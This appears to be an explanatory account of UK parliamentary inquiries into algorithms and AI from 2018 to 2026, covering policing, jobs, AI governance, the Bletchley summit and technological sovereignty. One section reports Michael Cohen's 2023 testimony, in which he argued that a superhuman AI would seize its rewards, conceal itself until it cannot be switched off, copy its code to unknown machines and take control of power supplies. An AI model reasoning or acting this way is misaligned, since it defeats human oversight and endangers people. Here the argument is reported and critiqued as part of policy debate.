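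Both Commons reports predate the algorithm used to set exam grades in 2020. The government cancelled school exams that year because of COVID-19, and the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers in England had proposed. It lowered almost 40% of A-level grades, partly based on each school's past results. Ministers abandoned it on 17 August, four days after students received their results. The Commons Education Committee had urged Ofqual in July to publish its model immediately so that others could examine it, but Ofqual waited until results day. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, also chaired the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

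### The Lords inquiry into police technology

In 2018, MPs heard that only 14% of British police forces used algorithms for intelligence work. The Lords set up the Justice and Home Affairs Committee in April 2021, and its first report, *Technology rules?* (2022), covered England and Wales. By March 2022 the peers were "taken aback" by the number of AI tools potentially in use without proper oversight, according to the Law Gazette.

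Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, who had given evidence to the MPs' inquiry when she worked for the civil liberties group Liberty, explained live facial recognition to the peers. She said that police put a camera in a public place, and software compares the faces of people walking past with a watch list and alerts officers to possible matches. The MPs had cited Big Brother Watch's warning, in a briefing for a Lords debate in March 2018, that the technology might be unreliable and racially biased. The Home Office had told the MPs that an operator must confirm each match and that police did not arrest people "solely on the basis of matches".

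Government witnesses also defended predictive tools. One told the peers that police increasingly saw uses for data analytics in everything from tackling antisocial behaviour to "identifying those who are likely to be murderous", according to another UK Parliament transcript. Finding likely murderers is much harder than HART's task because murder is rare, so even an accurate tool would flag many people who would never kill anyone.

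The committee feared that "algorithmically manipulated evidence" could make trials unfair, and that officers might trust the software too much. It made several recommendations:

- a compulsory register of algorithms, because it was otherwise "virtually impossible" to find out where police used them, according to UKAuthority's *Lords committee calls for better oversight of AI in justice system*
- a duty of candour on the police
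- a national body to set scientific and quality standards, which Connelly, in *‘A new Wild West’*, reported would extend to the rest of the public sector
- certification of new tools, and a power to impose moratoria on them

The peers went well beyond the explanations MPs had asked for in 2018. They wanted someone to check whether a tool worked before the police used it.

The government replied on 23 June 2022. It was "not persuaded" of the need for a national body, and said certification could "create false confidence" and cost too much, according to Computer Weekly. It also rejected moratoria because they would delay new equipment. The argument about false confidence is weak because the committee was worried that officers already trusted uncertified tools too much.

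When peers debated the report that November, the Home Office minister Lord Sharpe also rejected a statutory ethics committee. According to Hansard's *Technology Rules* (2022), he cited the report as proof that Parliament provided scrutiny, and listed the work of existing oversight bodies, which he acknowledged might overlap. The committee had struggled with this during its hearings, when one official after another named more organisations and the chair, Baroness Hamwee, asked for a written list of them all.

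In the same debate Lord Paddick, a former senior police officer, described a kind of bias that a register might not reveal. He distinguished the "first-degree racism" of a tool such as HART from "second-degree racism" in where police choose to use new technology. If they use it mainly in poor neighbourhoods, he argued, the crimes of better-off people will seem even harder to solve. Even an accurate tool could therefore contribute to unfair policing.

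The committee returned to live facial recognition in January 2024. It wrote to the Home Secretary that police had no clear legal basis for using the technology and asked for specific legislation, which the government declined to introduce, Computer Weekly reported. The Commons committee had already called for a moratorium in July 2019. In July 2025, under the Labour government, a peer asked why ministers still left the decision to 43 separate police forces. The minister replied that data protection, equality and human rights law already protected the public, according to Hansard's *Police*.

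## Inquiries into work and business use, 2019 and 2026

While other committees examined the use of algorithms in courts, banking and policing, the Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee returned to the first question of the 2016 robotics inquiry, which was how machines would affect jobs. It reported in September 2019. Its successor, the Business and Trade Committee, took up the question again in 2026, when the technology concerned was mostly language models.

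### "Too few" robots

Rachel Reeves, the Labour MP who later became Chancellor, chaired the first inquiry. According to the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Automation and the future of work* (2019), members concentrated on physical automation (robots and autonomous systems) because the Lords had already covered AI. They visited Japan, where they saw robots building robots in a factory, and heard 20 witnesses over four days. The robot makers Fanuc, Siemens and ABB testified first, followed by engineers, the online grocer Ocado, the industry body techUK, economists, two trade union officials and one minister. Nick Jennings, who had told MPs in 2016 that general AI was extremely distant, returned to discuss university research.

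The committee concluded that Britain's problem was too few robots in the workplace. In 2015 the country had 10 robots for every million hours worked, compared with 167 in Japan, and in 2017 it received only 0.6% of the world's industrial robot shipments. Members argued that if British firms did not automate, foreign firms would, and investment and jobs would move overseas.

The comparison with Japan is weaker than it looks because Japan has larger car and electronics industries, which use most industrial robots. The committee had better evidence from research covering 1993 to 2007, which attributed up to a tenth of economic growth across industrialised nations to robots. Neither figure shows what would happen to workers replaced by robots.

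The committee had expected some pessimism about jobs, but every witness it heard was hopeful, including the Trades Union Congress (TUC), and it wrote that this had shaped its own view. It was more critical of the same optimism from the business minister, Andrew Stephenson, who was confident that no sector would suffer destabilising job losses but could not name anything the government was doing to prevent them. The committee called for an action plan for the sectors most at risk and a national robot strategy.

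The trade union Prospect's response, *UK risks losing out on robots and automation*, welcomed the report but complained that people too often discussed automation as something "happening to workers, not with them". The government replied on 12 February 2020, according to the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Government Response to the Committee's Twenty-third Report of Session 2017-19*. This was nearly five months after the report was published, with a general election in between.

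### How researchers produced the job-loss estimates

The committee cited three estimates, by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

| Study | Workers covered | Share at high risk | What the researchers rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | United States | 47% | Whole occupations |
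| OECD, 2018 | Member countries | 14% | Tasks that individual workers reported doing |
| ONS, 2019 | England | 7.4% | Tasks, using a version of the OECD's approach |

Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers to help them judge 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained an algorithm on those judgements, using nine measures from an American government database, such as how much originality, persuasion or manual dexterity a job requires. The algorithm gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and Frey and Osborne counted anything above 70% as high risk. They used the same method to produce the 35% figure for the UK that MPs heard in 2016.

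The OECD's economists objected that two people with the same job title may do quite different things. They reused the 70 judgements but applied them to a survey in which individual workers described their tasks. Many people in occupations rated as high-risk spent part of their time on work that was hard to automate. As a result, far fewer people crossed the 70% line.

Most of the fall from 47% to 7.4% comes from changes in method and country, so it does not mean that the danger had receded. An error in the original 70 judgements would affect all three results. The committee also described the ONS figure as a share of UK workers, although the study covered only England. It was right to complain that the press, when covering such numbers, rarely told readers when the jobs would go or what anyone could do about it.

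The estimates also affected which workers the committee worried about. The ONS found that women held 70.2% of the jobs at high risk, and that people in their twenties held over 45%. Workers with A-levels or lower qualifications held almost 60% of them, and the risk was concentrated in poor, former industrial areas. Witnesses disagreed about older workers. Ian Brinkley, for the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, thought they deserved the most concern because they had fewer chances to retrain, while the economist Christopher Pissarides thought their tasks were harder to automate.

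Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist, warned members that machines could often deal with uncertainty better than people. The committee accepted that AI might reduce the value of lawyers, accountants and clinicians, but it made no separate recommendation for them. The main estimates of automation gave it no grounds for one, because Frey and Osborne had treated originality and persuasion as obstacles to automation. Language models have since become good at both.

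### Management by algorithm, 2021

In November 2021 the APPG on the Future of Work published *The New Frontier*, a report on employers' use of software to monitor and manage workers. The report linked constant tracking and automatic targets to worse mental and physical health among workers. The group proposed an Accountability for Algorithms Act, which would require companies and public bodies to assess how their systems affected workers and act on what they found.

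This applied the data ethics framing to the workplace, with the same concern for explanation and redress as the Commons algorithms report of 2018. The group also had some overlap in personnel with the 2019 inquiry, since its secretariat was the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body that Pissarides co-chaired.

Parliament did not pass the proposed Act. In July 2026 Adam Cantwell-Corn of the TUC was still asking MPs for legislation, including a ban on algorithms that offer drivers different pay for the same job. The same day, the government opened a consultation on workplace monitoring, with options ranging from guidance to regulation. Two months later, in a report mostly about equality and privacy, the Joint Committee on Human Rights described AI systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

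### Growth first, 2024–2026

The Labour government elected in 2024 treated AI mainly as a source of growth. In its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, it promised to increase public computing capacity for AI twentyfold by 2030. Committees that examined particular uses of AI mostly assumed that it would spread.

The Public Accounts Committee, which checks whether public money is well spent, published *Use of AI in Government* in March 2025. It found that old computer systems were likely to obstruct ministers' plans, and that 21 of the 72 highest-risk systems still had no funding for repair. Its main concern was that AI projects in government would fail or never start.

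The Treasury Committee came closer to asking whether adoption had gone too fast. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), it found that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by taking a wait-and-see approach to AI. More than three-quarters of financial firms were already using the technology. The committee accepted that they would continue to do so and asked regulators to test how the sector would cope if AI caused a market shock.

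The Business and Trade Committee published its seven priorities for 2026 a few weeks later, with "AI, productivity and the future workforce" first. techUK's *Priorities for growth* (2026) records that the industry body had advised the committee on these priorities in writing and in person.

### April 2026: the race, the hype and the investors

The Business and Trade Committee set out to study the "opportunities and costs" of AI for business and the workforce, and expected it to eliminate some jobs and create others. The committee closed its call for evidence on 3 April 2026 and heard 30 witnesses on three afternoons between April and July. Sarah Edwards, who chaired the first session, opened by describing a global race to build the most advanced systems.

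Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, rejected the word "race". He told the Business and Trade Committee that a race has one winner, and that thinking in those terms would draw Britain away from problems in health, social care and education. He thought that ministers were advised mainly by people with something to sell, and that they should instead ask what small firms and local councils needed. He had been helping planning officers in South Cambridgeshire to build their own AI tools for about £20,000 when the government announced that Google would help with planning across the country.

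The committee's choice of witnesses somewhat supports him. Six of the eight people it heard that afternoon came from Microsoft, a data-centre company, techUK, an investment fund, the private capital industry's trade body and a network of software executives.

Wendy Hall, who had given evidence to the Lords AI committee in 2017, was more sceptical about the companies. She accepted that Anthropic was being careful when it called its new Mythos model too dangerous to release, but she saw a good deal of marketing in the announcement and said that the companies "cry wolf all the time". On this occasion, at least, the danger was real. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) later reported that a preview of the model, working with one researcher for 60 hours, found an attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital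 signatures that had survived two years of expert review.

Hall also believed that "we have time", even on jobs, because the technology was not moving as fast as Silicon Valley claimed. She wanted Britain to use that time to build an industry that tests AI products before release.

The investors mostly worried that promising companies would leave. Simon Menashy, of the venture capital firm MMC Ventures, told the Business and Trade Committee that about 85% of the money for growth-stage British AI companies came from abroad. Karim Palant, of the trade body UK Private Capital, estimated that foreign pension funds put about 16 times as much into British venture and growth investment as British ones did. Phill Robinson, the founder of the executives' network, said of frontier AI, "that ship has sailed", and wanted Britain to concentrate on applying the technology in industries it already knew,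 such as finance and pharmaceuticals.

### June 2026: what small firms were seeing

Witnesses at the small-business session gave the most figures, but these are hard to reconcile. Paul Wilson of the Federation of Small Businesses told the Business and Trade Committee that 55% of small firms were knowingly using AI, with average gains of 11% in productivity and 3% in revenue. David Spence of the government agency Innovate UK cited a survey in which 75% of businesses using AI reported a 50% increase in productivity. Dave Sellick, an accountant with about 50 business clients, had not yet seen a measurable return.

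An increase of 50% would be extraordinary for any technology. Businesses' self-reports are also a poor basis for national estimates, since firms that are pleased with a new tool may credit it with gains that have other causes. Sellick's sample was tiny, but he was describing his clients' accounts.

Sellick also argued that AI could not replace accountants because its answers are only probably right. But human accountants make mistakes too, so the useful comparison is of error rates and the cost of checking the work. His stronger point was that many small firms do not keep their accounts in a form that AI can use. He said selling AI to them was like "ordering more icing without cakes".

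Wilson said that small firms were not cutting many jobs because of AI, and that some were using it to do the work of staff they had already let go to save money. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat member, thought the largest AI companies' spending would lead to the loss of a great many administrative jobs, perhaps very quickly, and asked whether the witnesses took this seriously. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, who had appeared for techUK in 2019, said she could not predict what would happen.

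### July 2026: workers and ministers

Frey opened the last session, 13 years after the 47% estimate. He told the Business and Trade Committee that AI was not yet having much effect on the labour market, apart from pockets such as translation and coding. He thought those were exceptions because computers can easily check their output, while most work still needs a person to verify it.

He expected the next effects to differ from those he had modelled in 2013. AI might make accountancy simple enough for London firms to hire accountants in Manila. A householder who fixes a boiler with AI's help takes work from a heating engineer, although no machine has replaced the engineer. An estimate based on whether a machine can do each task would miss both effects.

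Frey also called the emphasis on adoption "somewhat premature". He said that if everyone used AI to write emails, the result would be more emails, and that productivity would rise only if firms found new products and better uses for AI. Baroness Lane-Fox, who chairs a London taskforce on AI and jobs, wanted the government to act at once to give everyone access to the tools and proper training. She declared that she sits on the board of Multiverse, which sells such training.

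Cantwell-Corn said British Gas was about to make 500 call-centre workers redundant because customers were using chatbots, and that the remaining staff were dealing with the angriest callers and the hardest problems for no more pay. He added that in American cities with driverless taxis, the remaining drivers were earning about 10% less. The TUC (2026) argued that month that employees understand the practical risks of new technology better than boards and suppliers do, and so are well placed to judge where it will help. Frey made a similar point to members, citing evidence that firms that let junior staff make decisions gained the most during the computer revolution.

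Three ministers then defended the policy of encouraging adoption. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Business and Trade Committee that Britain would work on only a few areas at the frontier and put most of its effort into spreading the technology. Blair McDougall, the small business minister, calculated that a 1% productivity gain for 10 million trained workers would add £7.5 billion to the economy.

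Maynard then moved the discussion well beyond jobs by quoting a government report on scenarios for 2030, which warned of "potentially even existential harms" if the government did not intervene. Narayan said the scenario had a low probability, but that he took it very seriously because its effects would be so great. No witness had prompted the member's question, and the inquiry's published purpose did not mention safety.

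### Whether AI is costing jobs

In 2019, workers in routine and less qualified jobs were thought to be most exposed, but by 2026 highly paid professionals and office staff were. Women are prominent in both accounts, in 2019 because they did most of the work rated as routine, and in 2026 because they hold many of the office jobs whose tasks language models can perform. The committee relied mainly on predictions of what machines could do in 2019, but in 2026 it could ask what firms were already doing.

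Narayan said there was no sign of net job losses in Britain, and no systematic pattern by age, gender or place. He based this on recent work that the AI Economics Institute, a new government research body, had done with private data companies. Frey had told the committee earlier that afternoon that the data needed to track such changes in real time did not exist.

Studies published since then disagree, particularly about young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that French firms had hired fewer young people on permanent contracts in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible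 fall in total headcount. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

The French result shows how Narayan could be right about net losses while young people were already suffering. A firm that stops recruiting beginners can keep its headcount steady for years. Cantwell-Corn had described this among programmers, with experienced staff earning more and companies hiring fewer juniors. The American and French findings are harder to reconcile with Narayan's statement that there was no pattern by age, unless Britain is different. None of the three studies covers Britain, so they cannot show whether it is.

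Ministers still emphasise AI's benefits. The Labour MP Afzal Khan asked what the government was doing about job displacement. In its reply of 8 September, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), the government began with AI's benefits, then listed the AI Economics Institute, free training and apprenticeships, and ended by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation".

By 6 November 2026 the committee had not published a report on AI and the workforce. It had by then taken on responsibility for science and become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It instead used some of the evidence in its safety report later that month. That report began with an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and cited the April session in support of exporting AI testing services.

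## Commons inquiry into the governance of AI, 2022–2024

The Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI on 20 October 2022, initially to study biased algorithms. Its first witness, three months later, was Michael Osborne. Parliamentary committees had cited his estimates of automation since 2015. He and a younger colleague warned MPs that AI might kill everyone, and the committee never fully decided how to respond.

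### What the committee asked for

The inquiry's official page, UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, lists the committee's concerns as biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and unexplained decisions. MPs also wanted to know how people could challenge automated decisions, according to UKAuthority's *Impact of AI on the public sector select committee inquiry launched*. The government had promised a white paper on regulating AI, and the committee planned to judge whether ministers had the right approach. These concerns fit the data ethics framing and are close to what the committee had studied in 2018. The official description does not mention catastrophe or loss of control.

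The deadline for written evidence was 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People who met the deadline therefore had not used the program that dominated the hearings when they wrote their evidence.

Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Science and Technology Committee, opened the first hearing on 25 January 2023 by reading out three questions that ChatGPT had written for the inquiry. They concerned responsible and transparent development, the effect on jobs, and the balance between innovation and protection from harm. According to the transcript, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), the clerks thought ChatGPT had probably found the inquiry's terms of reference and repeated them. This is very unlikely, because ChatGPT could not then search the web and its training data ended in 2021. More probably, the committee's questions had become so standard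 that a program trained on older documents could produce them.

### The argument for extinction

Maike Osborne gave evidence with Michael Cohen, a doctoral student in engineering science at Oxford. (The transcript lists her as "Michael Osborne", but her college, Exeter, names her as Maike in its account of the hearing, *Fellow in Engineering Science Professor Maike Osborne speaks*.) They had already used the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk" in their written evidence.

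As in 2016, Osborne was cautious about dates, saying that AI might match or far exceed people this century but not immediately, and that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with a sticking plaster. Unlike in 2016, Osborne also discussed what would follow if AI did surpass people.

Cohen raised extinction when Tracey Crouch, a Conservative, asked about the risks that AI poses to users and to people who come across it in everyday life. He said that superhuman AI, meaning AI better than people at nearly every task, carried a different class of risk because "it could kill everyone". His argument went as follows:

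1. Developers do much of their long-term training of AI in roughly the way people train animals, by rewarding the behaviour they want. A dog learns to do whatever earns it a treat.
2. If the dog finds the treat cupboard, it can help itself without doing any tricks. A bear in the woods would probably take the whole bag from its trainer by force.
3. An AI that cannot interfere with its rewards has to please its trainers to get them. If it became able to take control of the rewards, its algorithm would favour doing so, and its behaviour would change completely.
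4. A system much more intelligent than people would then try to make its supply of rewards secure. It would put as much energy as it could into this, leaving none for humanity.

In this argument, people die because the system uses the resources they need, and it need not be hostile. Osborne had made a related point earlier, when Dawn Butler, a Labour member, asked about bias. Osborne told the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for pulling a child out of the Seine, and then began pushing children in to rescue them. Osborne said that AI pursues the goals people state, which may differ from the goals they want.

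The weakest step is the assumption that an AI trained with rewards comes to want the reward itself and plans far ahead to get it. Training might instead leave it with other habits or aims, some of which could also be dangerous but would not necessarily lead it to seize the world's energy. Nobody at the hearing questioned this assumption.

Osborne agreed with everything Cohen had said and added two arguments. The first was that AI tries to capture what allowed humans to transform the earth, so a successful version might be as dangerous to people as people were to the dodo. The second was that companies and countries were in an arms race. He said Google had announced that it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted in releasing AI tools because of competition from OpenAI. Computer Weekly led its report of the session with the arms race.

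### Objections and remedies

Most of the scepticism came from MPs. Stephen Metcalfe, who co-chaired the APPG on AI, asked, "surely we can just pull the plug?" Cohen agreed that people could do so today, but said that a system much cleverer than people would avoid raising the alarm while they could still switch it off, and might copy its code to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this unrealistic and asked whether developers could at least check that a model behaved predictably. Cohen replied that tests would not help much against a catastrophic risk. This follows from the third step of his argument, because testers see the system only while it is still under control.

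Aaron Bell, a Conservative, compared the warning to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might destroy the universe. Cohen said that experts had looked closely at CERN and stopped worrying, whereas a closer look at AI had made the danger seem more real. Physicists could check the fear about CERN against well-tested theories, but nobody has a comparable theory of machines more intelligent than people. Without one, Cohen's conclusion is less certain, and confident reassurance is also harder to justify.

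Katherine Fletcher, another Conservative, suggested regulating AI so that it knew it depended on people for electricity and spare parts. Cohen answered that an advanced system would start to care about power failures, because they would threaten its goals. In his account, this dependence gives a system a motive to take control of the electricity supply.

Cohen proposed rules for "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world", not a general ban on AI. He would have exempted systems that only make predictions or imitate people, arguing that an imitation is no more likely to take over the world than the person it copies. The distinction was already hard to apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had first trained to predict human writing and then rewarded for answers that people liked. Developers have since also rewarded such models for completing long tasks on their own.

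Bell asked whether the world could enforce such rules. Cohen compared superhuman AI to a button on Mars that was labelled "geopolitical dominance" but killed everyone, and said that nobody who understood this would race to press it. The comparison leaves out the profits that companies can make from AI before it becomes superhuman. Osborne was a little more hopeful, because countries had limited the use of nuclear weapons for decades.

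Neither of them claimed to know when the danger would arrive. Cohen saw a small chance that it would come within five years and a chance that it would take another 60. He thought this uncertainty was a reason to prepare for it to come early.

The next panel consisted of Katherine Holden of techUK and Manish Patel, who ran the medical AI company Jiva.ai. Metcalfe asked them how to prevent a "dystopian future" that he did not necessarily expect. Holden said that regulators needed more capacity and better coordination. Patel wanted stricter treatment of AI that worked towards human-like intelligence, but only once developers put it into products, to avoid stifling research. This would be too late if a system became dangerous during development. Neither witness disputed Cohen's reasoning.

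The committee then moved on to medicine, schools, music and policing. It heard 33 witnesses in all. None came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, although researchers from both had sent written evidence.

### The twelve challenges

The committee, now called the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), on 31 August. ChatGPT wrote the first paragraph, which the members used to show that the technology was widely useful but "not yet a perfect substitute" for existing ways of working. The report identified twelve challenges for policymakers, and the committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) proposed answers nine months later.

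| Challenge | The problem, August 2023 | The proposed answer, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bias | AI can introduce or perpetuate unacceptable biases | Developers and users must reduce bias as well as admit it |
| 2. Privacy | AI can identify people and use their data in unwanted ways | Data protection must keep up with AI |
| 3. Misrepresentation | AI can fake what people say and do | Hold to account those who make or allow fakes |
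| 4. Access to data | A few organisations hold the largest datasets | Provide access and manage it responsibly |
| 5. Access to compute | Few organisations have enough computing power | Widen access |
| 6. Black box | Some models cannot explain their results | Accept this and test the outputs |
| 7. Open source | Open code may help innovation; closed code may be easier to regulate | Ask whether the market is competitive |
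| 8. Copyright | Some models use other people's work | Government should broker a licensing scheme |
| 9. Liability | Policy must settle who pays for harm | Government and regulators should help the courts |
| 10. Employment | AI will disrupt jobs | Rely mainly on education |
| 11. International coordination | Countries must develop rules together | A global regime may be neither realistic nor desirable |
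| 12. Existential | "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life" | Do not ignore it, but concentrate on "the here and now" |

The committee listed bias and privacy, which are data ethics concerns, first and the existential challenge last, though it did not say that it had ranked them. It stated the other eleven challenges in its own voice and attributed only the existential one to "some people". It added that if the threat was possible, governance must provide "protections for national security". Such protections are better suited to an enemy who uses AI to make a weapon than to an AI that nobody controls.

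The committee supported this challenge with warnings from two men who worked with the government. Ian Hogarth, an investor whom ministers had chosen to chair a new taskforce on advanced AI, had written that "God-like AI" might make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Matt Clifford, a government adviser, had said that models might within two years be dangerous enough to "kill many humans". The committee took both remarks from the press, along with those of two sceptics, including Joelle Pineau of Meta, who thought talk of artificial general intelligence left no room for rational discussion of other outcomes. The written evidence it used came from Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Cambridge researcher Richard Moulange, who warned about new biological weapons and threats to nuclear deterrence.

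The committee included Osborne's comparison with nuclear weapons and Cohen's example of a button on Mars from the January hearing, but left out the examples of the dog and the bear. It reported that experts disagreed about extinction but did not explain why any of them expected it. It also omitted Cohen's proposal to regulate systems that plan far ahead.

Elsewhere the committee wrote that AI should not be seen as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions", but it cited no evidence for this. Cohen's argument does not require sentience, and Osborne had used autonomy to define AI in her first answer.

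### The proposed Bill and the Bletchley summit

Under the government's March 2023 white paper, existing regulators would apply five principles, such as fairness and safety, without any new legal duty at first. The committee accepted this as a starting point but worried that the EU would set the standard if Britain waited. It asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the parliamentary session due to begin in November. It calculated that if Parliament waited until after the next election, a new law was unlikely before late 2025.

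The committee mainly suggested that this Bill require regulators to have "due regard" to the five principles. Such a law would not have affected the systems Cohen wanted to restrict. The committee was also unconvinced that a pause in developing the most advanced models, which some observers had demanded, was "deliverable", and it warned that established companies sometimes seek regulation to keep out competitors.

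Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, had announced in June that Britain would hold an international summit on AI safety. The committee wanted the summit to base its discussions on the twelve challenges and to invite as many countries as possible. It also asked for a separate forum in which democracies could protect one another from hostile states. The government invited China but set a narrower agenda than the committee had requested. Four of the summit's five objectives concerned the safety of frontier AI, and the fifth was to show how safe development would enable AI to be used for good.

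Leaders, officials and companies met at Bletchley Park for an AI summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *Prime Minister's representative to AI Summit questioned on UK approach* (2023), a notice about its next hearing, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described the summit as dealing with "one major area of future risk", and said its own challenges were about the effects of AI "right now".

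Clifford, who had represented Sunak at the summit, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November. He pointed to a declaration by 28 countries and the EU, a planned scientific report inspired by the UN's climate panel, and further summits in South Korea and France. Leading developers had also agreed to let governments test models for the most extreme risks before release. Emran Mian, a senior civil servant, said that companies which tested only their own models would be "marking their own homework".

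That month Hogarth's taskforce, which had started with £100 million, became the AI Safety Institute, a permanent public body that was to do the British testing. Parliament had not legislated for it. The Institute said that it was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The committee had contributed by welcoming the taskforce in August and asking for its membership and terms of reference.

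The King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, came a few days after the summit and contained no AI Bill. On 16 November the committee published the government's reply, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), in which ministers said they wanted to learn about models' abilities and risks "rather than rushing to legislate". In December, according to UK Parliament, Clark asked Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, whether to expect a Bill that session. She said no, but added that every government would have to legislate eventually.

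### The final report

The committee agreed its final report on 23 May 2024, the day after Sunak called a general election. The committee kept all twelve challenges in the same order and still supported regulation by sector, but no longer called for an immediate Bill. It said the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if voluntary commitments and existing powers proved inadequate. It asked ministers to say what would trigger a law, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, and to report to Parliament every three months on whether models had met the criteria.

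Members also changed their minds about the need for explanations. They began the inquiry concerned about unexplained decisions, and in 2018 the Lords AI committee had wanted to forbid important uses of systems whose decisions could not be explained. In 2024 the MPs accepted that some models would remain unexplainable and recommended testing their outputs. They called the black box problem perhaps the most far-reaching of AI's challenges, because a model might predict very well for reasons nobody could discover.

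Patel had given the committee a reason to be cautious about relying on tests. He described a program that seemed excellent at finding breast cancer in scans. Its developers investigated how it worked and found that it was reading the diagnosis printed in the corner of the image. Testing its outputs on similar scans would not have revealed this. Cohen had gone further and told the committee that tests could not rule out a catastrophe.

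The MPs' view of existential risk was close to that of the Lords committee that had criticised the government's focus on safety in February 2024. Ministers took existential risk more seriously. That month they had listed "autonomy risk" as one of three kinds of danger from AI, alongside social harms and deliberate misuse.

The committee was more worried about access to models. In April Politico had reported that only Google DeepMind had let the Institute test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. The Institute had published results for five models, all already available to the public. Donelan did not tell the Commons which unreleased models the Institute would test. The committee wrote that its concern applied only if the reports were true. It asked the government to list the models the Institute had tested and the changes that developers had made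 or refused to make, and to name any company that had denied access.

This request shows how little power there was to enforce the Bletchley agreement. The committee proposed no penalty except publicity for a company that broke its promise, and it did not ask for a legal right to test. It was firmer about the £10 million the government had offered regulators to improve their knowledge of AI. It calculated that an equal share for each of 14 regulators would be about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain.

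A new government replied to the report. Labour had won the July 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a pledge quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The new committee published the government's response, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report. Ministers had still not introduced a Bill by December 2025, according to LabourList.

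### Dependence on foreign AI, 2026

In the new Parliament, under Chi Onwurah, the committee turned to the danger that Britain might lose access to AI it had come to rely on, which does not fit any of the three main framings. In a Commons debate in March 2026, Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat member of the committee, proposed defining sovereign technology as something "that a foreign power could not switch off" (Hansard, 2026). Onwurah agreed that control mattered. In a report on digital government, the committee called reliance on a few technology suppliers an "unacceptable point of weakness" for public infrastructure, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026).

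The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee began studying international scientific partnerships in April 2025 and published its findings, *Science diplomacy* (2026), on 7 July 2026. According to SCL's *This week's Tech-law round-up* (2026), the committee concluded that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies and that ministers had "no coherent strategic framework" for using British science in diplomacy. It wanted an overall plan for technological sovereignty. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) noted that an earlier Conservative policy had sorted technologies into those that Britain should own, develop with others or buy access to.

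The committee argued that recent American restrictions on advanced AI models showed that even an ally could cut Britain off, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, six days before the committee reported. An interruption of under three weeks does not prove that Britain would suffer lasting harm, but it shows that Washington could act quickly against a company on which British users relied.

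Onwurah wrote to ministers about the safety of AI agents that September, but in July her committee was mainly asking how Britain could secure more of the technology, which is expensive. The committee told the Commons on 9 July that the Secretary of State wanted sovereign capability in frontier models, computer chips and computing power, although her AI minister planned to focus most of Britain's effort elsewhere (statement reproduced in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*).

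## Lords inquiry into large language models, 2023–2024

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened its inquiry into large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, on 7 July 2023 (UK Parliament, *Large language models*, 2023). MPs were then halfway through their own inquiry into the governance of AI. The Lords committee, a permanent one chaired by the Conservative Baroness Stowell, covers the media, digital and creative industries. The committee reported in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, and told ministers that their policy had moved too far towards AI safety. But it also asked for stronger legal powers over dangerous models than MPs would request in May 2024.

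### The choice of three years

Before it heard any witnesses, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee limited its inquiry to the next three years. In its call for evidence, included in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the committee asked how the models would develop and what the greatest opportunities and risks would be in that period. It heard 41 witnesses. Opening the first hearing on 12 September 2023, Stowell said the committee would look at "the here and now", according to the House of Lords transcript.

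The first panel found this limit hard to keep to. Ian Hogarth, who ran the government's AI taskforce, was asked about hype over the next three years but talked about decades. He said the computing power available to a model had grown 100-million-fold in the past ten years and might grow up to a million-fold again in the next ten. He thought the technology was underhyped, because people do not intuitively think in exponentials.

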